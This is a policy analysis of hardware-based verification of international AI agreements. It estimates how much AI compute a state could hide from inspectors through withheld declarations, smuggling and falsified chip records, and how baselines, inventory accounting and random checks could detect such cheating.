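# How a state could cheat on hardware-based verification of AI agreements, and how much compute it could hide

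## What hardware verification checks and how a state could cheat

Several groups of researchers have proposed that governments limit the most powerful AI systems by international agreement, much as they have limited nuclear weapons. So far such agreements exist only as drafts. A state that limits its AI while its rivals carry on puts itself at a disadvantage, so few states will do so unless they can check on the others. A verifier, which may be a rival state or an international body, would do the checking. Most proposals have it start with the chips that AI runs on.

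An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100. "Compute" is the computing power that such chips supply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly at the American research institute RAND, argues against tracking other ingredients of AI instead of chips, because electricity has too many other uses and stored data and algorithms take up too little space. Chips are easier to track because a leading AI project needs thousands of them for months, and by early 2025 the largest projects were approaching hundreds of thousands.

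Few companies design AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* data set covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) that together account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. Large sites are also easy to see in satellite images. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses such images to study one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, where builders demolished villages to make room for it. The paper estimates the site's AI capacity at up to 286 megawatts, and its compute at roughly 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. However, Huawei was not trying to hide Horinger, and a state that intended to cheat would take more care.

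### What the chips do and how to count them

Developers use the same chips for training and inference. In training, a program runs data through a model to adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which the model attempts tasks, and a program scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. An agreement may forbid some training and allow inference, so the verifier has to tell them apart on identical hardware. Reinforcement learning makes that harder because the model has to run to produce its attempts, as it does in inference.

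According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and training. In 2024, most of the research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A cap on the size of a single training run therefore leaves most of a developer's chips lawfully in use for other work.

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. The H100-equivalent (H100e) expresses a mixed stock of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. For each type of chip, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

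The unit is convenient but somewhat crude. It records a chip's rated speed, which Huawei's chips in particular may fall short of in practice. It can also understate progress at running models. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when compute grew only 2.6-fold.

### What a verifier has to establish

For verifying AI agreements, Baker and colleagues adapted a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. States would first declare their large collections of chips and what they use them for. The verifier would then have to show that the declarations are both true and complete.

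A state could cheat on declared work by lying about what its chips did, or by reporting honestly and still breaking the rules, for example by openly deploying a model without the required approval and hoping nobody notices. For undeclared work, the verifier has to rule out both secret jobs on chips it knows about and the existence of chips it does not know about. Those chips could be in a corner of a known data center, in a building of their own, or spread across many places.

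A cheating state will pick whichever of these checks is least likely to catch it, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues add an exception that matters a great deal for estimating hidden compute: several violations, each too small to notice, could add up to a large one. They suggest leaving a margin for this. If two checks can each miss something, the verifier might set each threshold at half the amount that would matter overall. The margin becomes harder to maintain as the number of ways to cheat grows. With eight, the same reasoning would cut each threshold to an eighth of that amount.

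For the checking itself they describe six layers, each of which could in principle cover the whole job:

- security features inside the chips, which would include attestation, a cryptographically signed report by a chip about its identity, software, location or use;
- taps on the network between chips;
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use;
- whistleblower programs;
- interviews with staff;
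- national intelligence work.

Satellite images are only a supplement. Until research has advanced substantially, a determined state could probably get around all three technical layers. Governments could set up the layers that rely on people much sooner, but nobody knows how well these would work against a state that needs few accomplices and can count on their loyalty.

All of this applies to large-scale work, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. They exclude smaller projects, partly because policing them would mean intruding on ordinary computers.

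### An example of an agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would restrict much smaller amounts of compute. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers consider AI far smarter than humans a threat to human survival. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

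The ceiling is low enough that two 2025 models would have exceeded it. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The chip limit fits the ceiling reasonably well. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second at its peak. Sixteen of them, the most allowed in an unmonitored cluster, would at half speed take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where training requires approval, and about two years to reach 10^24, where it is forbidden. This calculation assumes that each cluster works alone, and the researcher Robi Rahman has found that many small linked sites could undermine the limit.

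The thresholds would also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that pace, after three years less than one H100 could do the work that took 16 at the start. This is why their draft also restricts research on AI algorithms, which they admit is controversial. Chip inspectors cannot enforce that restriction, so they would rely on interviews, informants and intelligence.

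Under the draft, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate existing chips, the coalition would track new ones from the factory, and inspectors would have continuing physical access to the sites where the chips run. Remote checks would come later, if at all. Scher and colleagues point out that the owner of chips that haven't been found could decline to install the new firmware.

### Where the chips come from, where they run and what the verifier hears

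Hidden compute is compute that a state uses for forbidden work without the verifier having clear evidence of it. To hide compute, a state has to get chips, put them somewhere and keep its account to the verifier consistent.

A state that wants to cheat may already own the chips it needs. It can divert them by moving them from a legitimate or monitored site to a secret one, or by holding them back from the first count when the agreement takes effect. A state short of chips can smuggle them in, rent time on machines abroad, or make its own in an undeclared factory. It can also use hardware that the agreement may not cover, such as gaming graphics cards, older AI chips and scientific supercomputers.

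The state must then house the chips. It could put them in a single large data center, underground or disguised, with enough power and cooling to run them. Or it could spread them over many small sites, or nodes, and train one model across them using low-communication training methods. With these methods, the best known of which is DiLoCo, distant groups of chips exchange data only occasionally. A secret training run is limited by both how many chips the state can obtain and how many it can hide, so smuggling in 100,000 chips helps little if the state can safely house only 10,000.

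A state could also keep its chips where the verifier expects them and lie about what they are doing. It might forge the chips' reports, or disguise forbidden training as permitted inference or as several smaller runs. This requires no secret facility or smuggling, so the evidence lies in records, measurements and people's memories. Detection also depends more on checks at declared sites, where the technical layers of verification are least mature.

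A state can also avoid most of the training. It can steal the weights of a finished model, or keep a copy of one it should have given up, and then needs only enough chips for inference. It can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). Chip limits that target large training runs do little against these methods. Scher and colleagues concede that once somebody has trained a model that is dangerous just to run, an agreement must also control inference, which takes more invasive measures.

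Each way of cheating can be measured by its size and by its detection lag, the time between the start of a violation and its discovery. A small stock of chips that stays secret for three years can do more computation than a large one that inspectors find in a month.

### How much compute there is

Chip companies had sold a total of about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because installation takes time, probably only 12 to 16 million of that was running. The stock had tripled within the year, so any figure from late 2025 is now badly out of date.

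A more recent total has to be inferred. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that just over 60 large AI sites, with about 12 million H100e in total, made up roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute in July 2026. That would imply about 44 million H100e worldwide, but the estimate is shaky because some of the 60 sites are still under construction. As a cross-check, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimated that world capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, which would take the total from 20 million to about 40 million by the end of July and 66 million by the end of 2026. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) found that the compute sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5 times a year. If that holds, the total at the end of 2026 would be about 53 million.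 A fair working figure for now is 50 to 65 million H100e, though nobody has counted it.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100e. Other American firms own additional chips. The estimate counts chips by owner, and some of them are in other countries, where American inspectors, or Americans trying to cheat, would have less freedom to act.

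Chinese companies held just over 5%, a little more than 1 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips and computers rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of everything China had, which implies a Chinese total of about 2 million, not far above the 1.7 million that OpenAI alone was using at the time.

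The figure for China could be well off. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At the ratio of power to compute in OpenAI's data centers at the end of 2025, that would be about 1.3 million H100e, twice the median estimate of smuggling, though the total may include chips that arrived in 2026. China's stock has also grown more slowly than the world's, so global rates would overstate its growth. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, China's main domestic supplier, to produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia.

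| Stock | H100e | Date | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, sold | about 20 million | end of 2025 | 12 to 16 million running |
| World, extrapolated | 50 to 65 million | end of 2026 | assumes that past growth continued |
| Five largest US owners | about 14 million | end of 2025 | some chips stand abroad; other US owners not included |
| China, without smuggled chips | just over 1 million | end of 2025 | leaves out compute rented abroad |
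| China, with smuggled chips | about 2 million | end of 2025 | smuggled part between 0.29 and 1.6 million |

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, however small a fraction of the world's stock they make up. A verifier that lost track of 1% of the chips the five American companies owned at the end of 2025 would miss about 140,000 H100e. The same 1% error in China would miss about 20,000.

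## Setting the amount of hidden compute that matters

Whether a verifier can tolerate losing track of 20,000 or 140,000 H100e depends on what a state could do with them. A verifier can set a limit on hidden compute in two ways, and the same hidden chips may exceed one limit but fall far short of the other.

An absolute threshold is the compute it takes to build a forbidden model, regardless of what anyone else has built. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the idea in this sense, as the level above which a violation becomes possible. An absolute threshold suits governments that fear the model itself. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it is still dangerous when a rival has a better one. A relative threshold is the compute it takes to catch up with or overtake the states that keep the agreement, and it suits governments that mainly fear losing a military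 or economic lead.

Proposals for the absolute threshold differ by a factor of a thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four draft regimes that would ban training above a fixed size. Scher and colleagues would ban it above 10^24 FLOP and Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, above 10^25, while the other two would allow runs up to 10^27. Scher and colleagues say they chose a low number because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model.

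### From chips to FLOP

Four numbers give the size of a training run:

FLOP = chips × operations per second × utilization × seconds

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so only a share of that peak speed, called utilization, goes into useful work. At 35% utilization, 100 H100e perform 100 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^16 operations a second. They reach 10^24 FLOP after about 29 million seconds, or eleven months. At the same utilization, 10,000 H100e perform about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in a year.

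| Hidden stock | Time to 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100e | 11 months | 9 years | 91 years | 910 years |
| 1,000 H100e | 33 days | 11 months | 9 years | 91 years |
| 10,000 H100e | 3 days | 33 days | 11 months | 9 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 8 hours | 3 days | 33 days | 11 months |

A skilled project could train faster than the table shows. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, assume 40% utilization and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones. On those assumptions, 100 H100e need less than five months to reach 10^24. The table also treats the chips as one efficient cluster, but a project that scattered them would lose some of their output.

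A small project can make up for a lack of chips by running longer, but a run that goes on too long achieves less than one that starts later with better chips and methods. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts the longest worthwhile run at one divided by the sum of the continuous growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At today's rates, that is about four and a half months. An agreement that slowed all three would raise the limit. If hardware efficiency grew 6% a year, software efficiency 50% and spending 3%, the limit would be about two years.

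In two years, 45 H100e can reach 10^24 FLOP. They would cost around $1.4 million at 2025 prices and make up about two millionths of the H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Rahman notes that going slowly gives informants and inspectors more time to find the project.

### The same chips against both thresholds

If a ban applies at 10^24 FLOP, a hidden stock of 10,000 H100e could perform about a hundred times that much computation in a year.

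Whether a hidden project with 10,000 H100e would let a state overtake others depends on what the others do. Berg and Ho estimate that xAI's Grok 3, the largest known training run in mid-2025, used about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the others had all stopped at that level, the hidden project would need more than three and a half years to match it with the same methods. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If the others had kept up that pace since Grok 3, under an agreement that required safety tests but set no ceiling on training compute, the largest runs would now use about 7 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take the hidden project more than 60 years.

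The relative threshold also depends on how many chips the agreement leaves in lawful use. If the world has 50 million H100e, a hidden 100,000 is 0.2% of the total. If governments had scrapped all but a million, it would be 10%. Destroying chips makes it harder to assemble enough for a large violation, but it makes any chips a state has hidden more valuable.

### How fast the threshold falls

Any fixed threshold becomes outdated as algorithms and data improve. Researchers often multiply a run's actual FLOP by the efficiency gain and call the product "effective compute".

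The threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues rely on comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of about tenfold a year when later stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The evidence is weak, as Epoch AI admits. Few developers publish their training compute, and some tune their models to do well on the tests researchers use to compare them.

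*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) used a slightly different measure, the rate at which the compute needed to reach a given level of test performance fell between 2023 and 2025. Scher calculated this rate for several levels, using only models that had reached the level with less compute than any before them. The median was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. For the next year, Scher forecast a 20-fold drop, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A critic in the comments argued that the method seemed unreliable because results for single levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold. The critic still thought threefold was too low, and forecast a drop of about 13-fold by September 2026.

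Scher's figure is a catch-up rate, meaning how fast the compute needed to match an existing ability falls. This is the rate that matters for an absolute threshold tied to a known model. Catch-up is probably faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the goal is reachable and can often train on a stronger model's outputs. A project trying to overtake the leaders has no stronger model to learn from, so the frontier rate is a better guide for the relative threshold.

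A reasonable working figure for catch-up is a tenfold gain in compute efficiency each year. At that rate, a job that takes 100 H100e eleven months today would take 10 next year and one the year after. At threefold a year, it would still take 11 after two years. At Rahman's 50% a year, which is meant for a world where governments restrict research, it would take 44. The size of the cluster inspectors must find therefore depends heavily on how well those restrictions work. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

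A covert project needs less compute if it can read the compliant side's papers or bribe its staff, because it benefits from their experiments without needing the chips to run them. As Barnett points out, frontier companies and smaller groups still publish research on training across scattered sites, which is about the most useful subject for a cheat. Some knowledge is harder to steal, such as code written for a particular machine or methods that help only on very large runs. Compliant states that improve their models mainly by adding chips therefore leave less for a covert project to copy.

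### What a covert project needs besides the final run

The table counts a single successful training run. A covert project would also need to run experiments, though fewer if it followed a known recipe. If experiments took half of its chip time, every figure in the table would double. Berg and Ho say that large jumps in scale require trial runs, which take time whatever the budget, and suggest this may be one reason OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected.

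Data would also constrain a secret project. Rahman estimates that runs of 10^26 FLOP and beyond need tens of trillions of tokens (fragments of words) of good text, more than anyone has assembled from the open web. A project without that much text would have to train repeatedly on what it had, with diminishing returns. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, attributes most apparent improvements in algorithms to better data. Two companies that label data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from AI developers. A secret project would struggle to place orders that large unnoticed. It might instead use a freely available model to write its training data.

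A covert project also needs people, and Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to advance the frontier. Barnett thinks this would make it hard for a government to recruit top researchers without anyone noticing their absence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising ways to check on research, including a group aimed at covert projects. A project that only repeats published work needs fewer top researchers, so it would be harder to detect through its hiring.

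AI systems that can do research would weaken this check and give hidden chips another use. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If each copy needed eight chips, 10,000 hidden chips could run 1,250 copies, all working on better methods. A state could then defeat the purpose of an agreement while doing very little forbidden training, and an estimate based only on the size of training runs would miss this.

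### Compute or ideas

How far a hidden project could get depends largely on whether compute or ideas drive AI progress, which is disputed. If ideas do, a clever team of people or AIs with a few thousand hidden chips could overtake a much larger rival, but if compute does, the team will fall further behind.

The strongest evidence that compute matters comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues. By an earlier estimate, algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations one at a time from small models and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature accounted for less than another tenfold. Much of the rest seems to come from a few changes that help more as runs get larger, above all the switch to the transformer,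 the design behind today's language models. In their experiments, a modern transformer was 6 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

This would help verifiers, because a project short of chips would gain less from the best published methods and could not test ideas that work only at scale. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusion about real models extrapolates the trend by another five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI finds the argument only suggestive. It also points out that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily.

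If AI systems do the research in a covert project, whether progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips depends on the returns to software research. If doubling the total research effort to date doubles efficiency, the returns are 1. Above 1, each improvement in the AI systems enables a larger one, so progress can accelerate. Below 1, it slows down. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI leans towards thinking that a shortage of compute would hold such a project back, but it does not rule out an acceleration. The AI Futures Project has modeled covert projects in detail, and its *Additional research for Plan A* reports that many of the team had different intuitions about them.

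The compute needed could also fall suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut it by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A verifier tracking a steady trend would get little warning of another such drop, and a method outside current deep learning might need far fewer chips.

On current evidence, a small hidden stock of compute looks much more dangerous as a way to catch up with others' AI capabilities than as a way to surpass them. This judgment is least reliable where AI systems can do most of the research themselves.

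### Borrowing from nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors settled a similar question decades ago. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines a "significant quantity" as the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, including an allowance for losses in manufacture. The agency also aims to detect a diversion in roughly the time a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. The goal is one month for separated plutonium, three months for spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

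A significant quantity can be set for compute, as it is for plutonium (eight kilograms), but the number of chips depends on how long they can run undetected, because fewer chips can do the same computation given more time. A verifier therefore has to choose a significant quantity of chips and a detection lag together. At the speeds used in the table, a verifier that could reliably find a hidden site within a month could tolerate about 1,100 H100e under a 10^24 limit, but only 90 if it took a year. Under a 10^25 limit, the figures are about 11,000 and 900. The verifier has to count the chips at all sites together, because *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that several groups of around 5,000 chips might carry out one large run between them.

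The analogy also fails in other ways. The plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall tenfold in a year, as the compute needed for a given level of capability can. A state with half the plutonium it needs cannot build a bomb, but with half the FLOP it can still train a somewhat weaker model. Inspectors who find stolen plutonium can take it away, but a finished model is a file, about one terabyte for the largest open models, and Barnett writes that nobody yet knows how to verify that a state has deleted every copy. Inspectors therefore have to detect a training run before it ends, which means within 33 days for 10,000 H100e and a limit of 10^25 FLOP.

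Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer to copy the chemical weapons treaty, whose inspectors also deal with materials that have many lawful uses. They propose similar tools for compute, including audits of large data centers and surprise inspections. This model fits the dual use of chips better, but it does not give a number for how many chips may go missing.

Accounting for chips is also far less precise than the thresholds require. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate from public data that about a million of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips are unaccounted for. That is more than 20,000 times the 45 chips that could reach 10^24 FLOP in two years. Governments with access to sales records could considerably reduce the number of unaccounted-for chips.

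## Estimating what can be diverted from declared stocks

The easiest chips for a state to hide are those it already owns, and the best time to hide them is before an agreement starts. Inspectors can discover by counting that a declared chip has been removed from a monitored site, but a count will not show that a chip is missing if the state left it out of its first declaration.

The first list, or baseline, therefore matters more than any later count. Scher and Thiergart propose locating all AI chips at one point in time and then monitoring them. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors also tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began.

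### Building the baseline

Sales records are the natural place to start, because few companies make AI chips. Outsiders have to infer the number sold from revenue and prices, and can check the result only against occasional disclosures. Epoch AI, for example, uses Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell by October 2025. Inspectors would see the actual records. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of them from chip designers and from the firms that build chips into servers. They argue that even secret government projects will have bought most of their chips somewhere along that supply chain.

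The records identify the first buyer more reliably than the final one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chips pass through server makers and a few large distributors to many small resellers around the world. Billing addresses often don't show where chips go. According to Fortune (2025), customers billed in Singapore accounted for about 18% of Nvidia's revenue, but shipments to Singapore accounted for only 1–2%.

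Of the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, public data link 15.7 million to a named company. Another 1.12 million belong to unspecified owners in China, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Inspectors would also need to know which buildings hold the chips, and Epoch AI's survey of the largest data centers had located only about 15% of them.

Some chips are missing from the sites for innocent reasons. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, ended 2025 with about 79,000 chips it had bought but not yet installed, or 15% of its stock. Nvidia held inventory worth $21 billion. A count that covered only working data centers would miss this inventory, and a state could pass off withheld chips as warehouse stock.

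Customs data can show chips crossing a border when a reseller's records are missing. Epoch AI combined this kind of data with domestic production figures to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. But the public categories are broad. For example, Tom's Hardware points out that the Taiwanese export figures group cheap notebooks with AI servers.

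Import and export records for the same trade may also disagree. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A mismatch like this is good evidence that chips moved, but it doesn't help anyone find them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points out that a state can also stay out of customs data altogether by making its own chips or using older ones.

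Serial numbers would link each chip to its sale if someone kept a register of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, has records of cumulative shipments but not of what each site holds now, and its general rules do not require buyers to keep inventory logs. A cheater can also move a serial number from one chip to another. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a quick screen, followed by attestation from the chip while it is switched on.

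Counting the chips at a site gives strong evidence about that site and none about others. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the figures for Chinese AI computing as lower bounds because the data cover only verified systems. Interviews with technicians, builders and suppliers can point inspectors to undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues rate these interviews as very useful to a government searching its own territory but only somewhat useful to foreign inspectors.

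### Resold and home-made chips

These sources are all weakest for the chips that a state could most easily withhold. Epoch AI's median estimate of China's official purchases from Nvidia since 2022 is 400,000 H100e, about a fifth of the roughly 2 million that China had at the end of 2025. An American inspector could check those purchases against Nvidia's sales records.

The smuggled chips, perhaps 660,000 H100e, are not recorded as sales to China. Epoch AI's evidence for them comes mainly from indictments and press reports. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of government records for diverted chips and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the total.

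Most of the rest were made by Huawei. Public data attribute these to Chinese customers as a group, and the full sales records belong to Huawei, which is based in the state that inspectors would be checking.

Chinese inspectors would have a similar problem in the United States. Google and Amazon design AI chips largely for their own data centers, so often no outside buyer has records that could confirm the declared number. But suppliers in other countries have records that would give inspectors a separate total to compare with the declaration. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced chips, and three firms, two of them South Korean, make the fast memory that AI chips need.

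A state could withhold roughly the difference between its actual stock and the lowest number it could declare without contradicting the evidence. Suppose China had 660,000 smuggled H100e, the median estimate, and declared 290,000, the bottom of the range. The declaration would fit the public evidence but omit 370,000 H100e. At 35% utilization, those chips could repeat the training of Grok 3 in about five weeks, if China could house and power them unnoticed. Intelligence agencies can probably narrow the range, but until they do, China could withhold hundreds of thousands of H100e.

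### Inventory accounting

Once a baseline exists, inspectors can check each site with one equation:

opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock = unexplained difference

Suppose a site starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000, reports removing 2,000 and has 117,400 at the end. Then 600 chips are unaccounted for. A similar gap may have occurred at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Epoch AI cites an allegation that Megaspeed's data centers held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had ordered, and that the missing chips may have gone to China.

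Nuclear inspectors use the same equation and call the result "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero for plutonium, because some sticks to equipment and every measurement has an error. Chips are whole objects, so a careful count should give zero, apart from clerical mistakes. A site that wanted to cheat would therefore falsify its record of removals, reporting diverted chips as broken, scrapped or sent elsewhere so that the equation still balanced.

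The more chip failures inspectors expect, the more false reports of failure a state could make unnoticed. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, whose operators replaced about 0.45% a year. That is about five chips a year, so the true rate could easily be twice or half the measured one, and it may differ at sites that run their chips harder. In a stock of a million, 0.45% is 4,500 chips. A state that reported double the real rate could divert 4,500 working chips a year on top of the real failures, and inspectors would struggle to prove the figure false.

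A state can also divert chips that have really failed, because some can be repaired. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction.

Scrapping could hide far more diverted chips than failures could. Owners now have little reason to scrap working chips because demand for older ones is strong, and a sudden increase in scrapping would look suspicious. That could change under an agreement that restricted what chips may do. If a stock of a million chips stopped growing and each chip lasted five years, 200,000 would leave the stock every year, more than 40 times the number that fail at the rate above.

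Chips in transit are another weak point. One proposed way to locate a chip is to measure how quickly it responds to signals from servers at known locations, but this works only after the chip is installed and connected to a network. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors accompany every major shipment.

Inspectors can close most of these openings by counting a chip as removed only after they see it destroyed or see it arrive at another monitored site. If they accept paperwork instead, a state can divert roughly the difference between the number of removals that would look normal and the number that actually happened. For failures alone, that is probably a few thousand chips a year for every million declared.

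### What random checks can find

Inspectors cannot examine every chip, but they can pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If a share *p* of the listed chips is missing and inspectors check *n* of them, then

chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of the declared chips are missing, each check of a randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 300 checks all find nothing is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 0.1% are missing, they need about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

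| Share missing | Checks for a 95% chance | Missing from 1 million chips | Missing from 2 million | Missing from 14 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 140,000 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 100 | 200 | 1,400 |

The number of random checks needed to detect missing chips depends on the share missing and hardly at all on the size of the stock, so relatively few checks can find a large theft. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random audits of a chip register would probably be enough, because a data center for training leading models needs so many chips.

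The argument is weaker if an agreement sets a low limit. Under a 10^24 FLOP limit, a verifier could tolerate about 1,100 missing H100e if it found them within a month, or 90 if it took a year. For a stock of a million H100s, the verifier would need about 2,700 checks every month or 33,000 once a year, which is nearly the same number per year. A world stock of 50 million would require about 1.7 million checks a year.

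One way to make such checks is to order owners to send in particular chips within a day or two. Avellar and Grunewald propose this for exported chips and expect it to add only a small fraction to the replacements that data centers already make. They are right for finding a 1% gap, which takes 300 requests, compared with 4,500 ordinary failures per million chips. Finding 90 missing chips among a million would take about seven times as many requests as failures.

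The calculation also assumes that inspectors choose from the whole list and that the state cannot move chips between sites to meet each request. If inspectors visit 10 of 100 sites and all the missing chips came from one site, they have a 10% chance of visiting it. Servers often hold eight chips, and a state may divert whole servers, so checking 300 chips in 38 servers is much less likely to reveal missing chips than checking 300 chips in 300 different servers. Inspectors must also test that the equipment works, because a state might show them dummy servers.

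Honest record-keeping errors make small thefts harder to recognize. If clerks have recorded one chip in a thousand wrongly, 3,000 checks will find about three discrepancies even if the state has taken nothing. If it has also removed 0.1% of its chips, the checks will find about six, and inspectors would have to investigate each one to tell the difference. If the records were perfect, 3,000 checks on a million chips would have a 50% chance of exposing a theft of only about 230, so the state can't be sure that even a small theft will go unnoticed.

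However, checking listed chips cannot reveal chips that were never listed. If a state owns a million chips and declares 900,000, inspectors could find all 900,000 in place and still know nothing about the other 100,000. Inspectors can also pick chips they see at a site and look for them on the list, but this exposes unlisted chips only at declared sites. To find chips at undeclared sites, inspectors need a list that the state did not write, such as a foreign producer's sales records, and can then ask the state to show them chips from it.

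### Warning time and countermeasures

A government negotiating an agreement knows months or years ahead that its chips will be counted, and it can use that time to buy through intermediaries, delay installing chips, or alter records. Buyers already act before rules take effect. Chip shipments to Malaysia surged 366%, which Tom's Hardware linked partly to purchases made ahead of an announced rule.

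The rapid growth of the world's stock makes this worse. If the stock multiplies by 2.5 to 3.3 each year, then after a year of talks, 60 to 70% of all existing chips would have been sold since the talks began. A register started on the first day of talks would therefore cover most chips by the last, even if it included none sold earlier. Older chips would remain a problem, though a shrinking one as long as sales kept growing. Some American rules already come close to such a register. For example, foreign data centers approved under one export program must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

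Scher and colleagues propose that governments track clusters above 1,000 H100e before the agreement takes effect. On the first day, inspectors would go to the major data centers to stop anyone removing chips, while aircraft monitored for suspicious movements. Inspectors would have until day 10 to register all clusters above 1,000 H100e, until day 100 to register those above 100 H100e, and two years to register the smallest clusters covered by the draft agreement.

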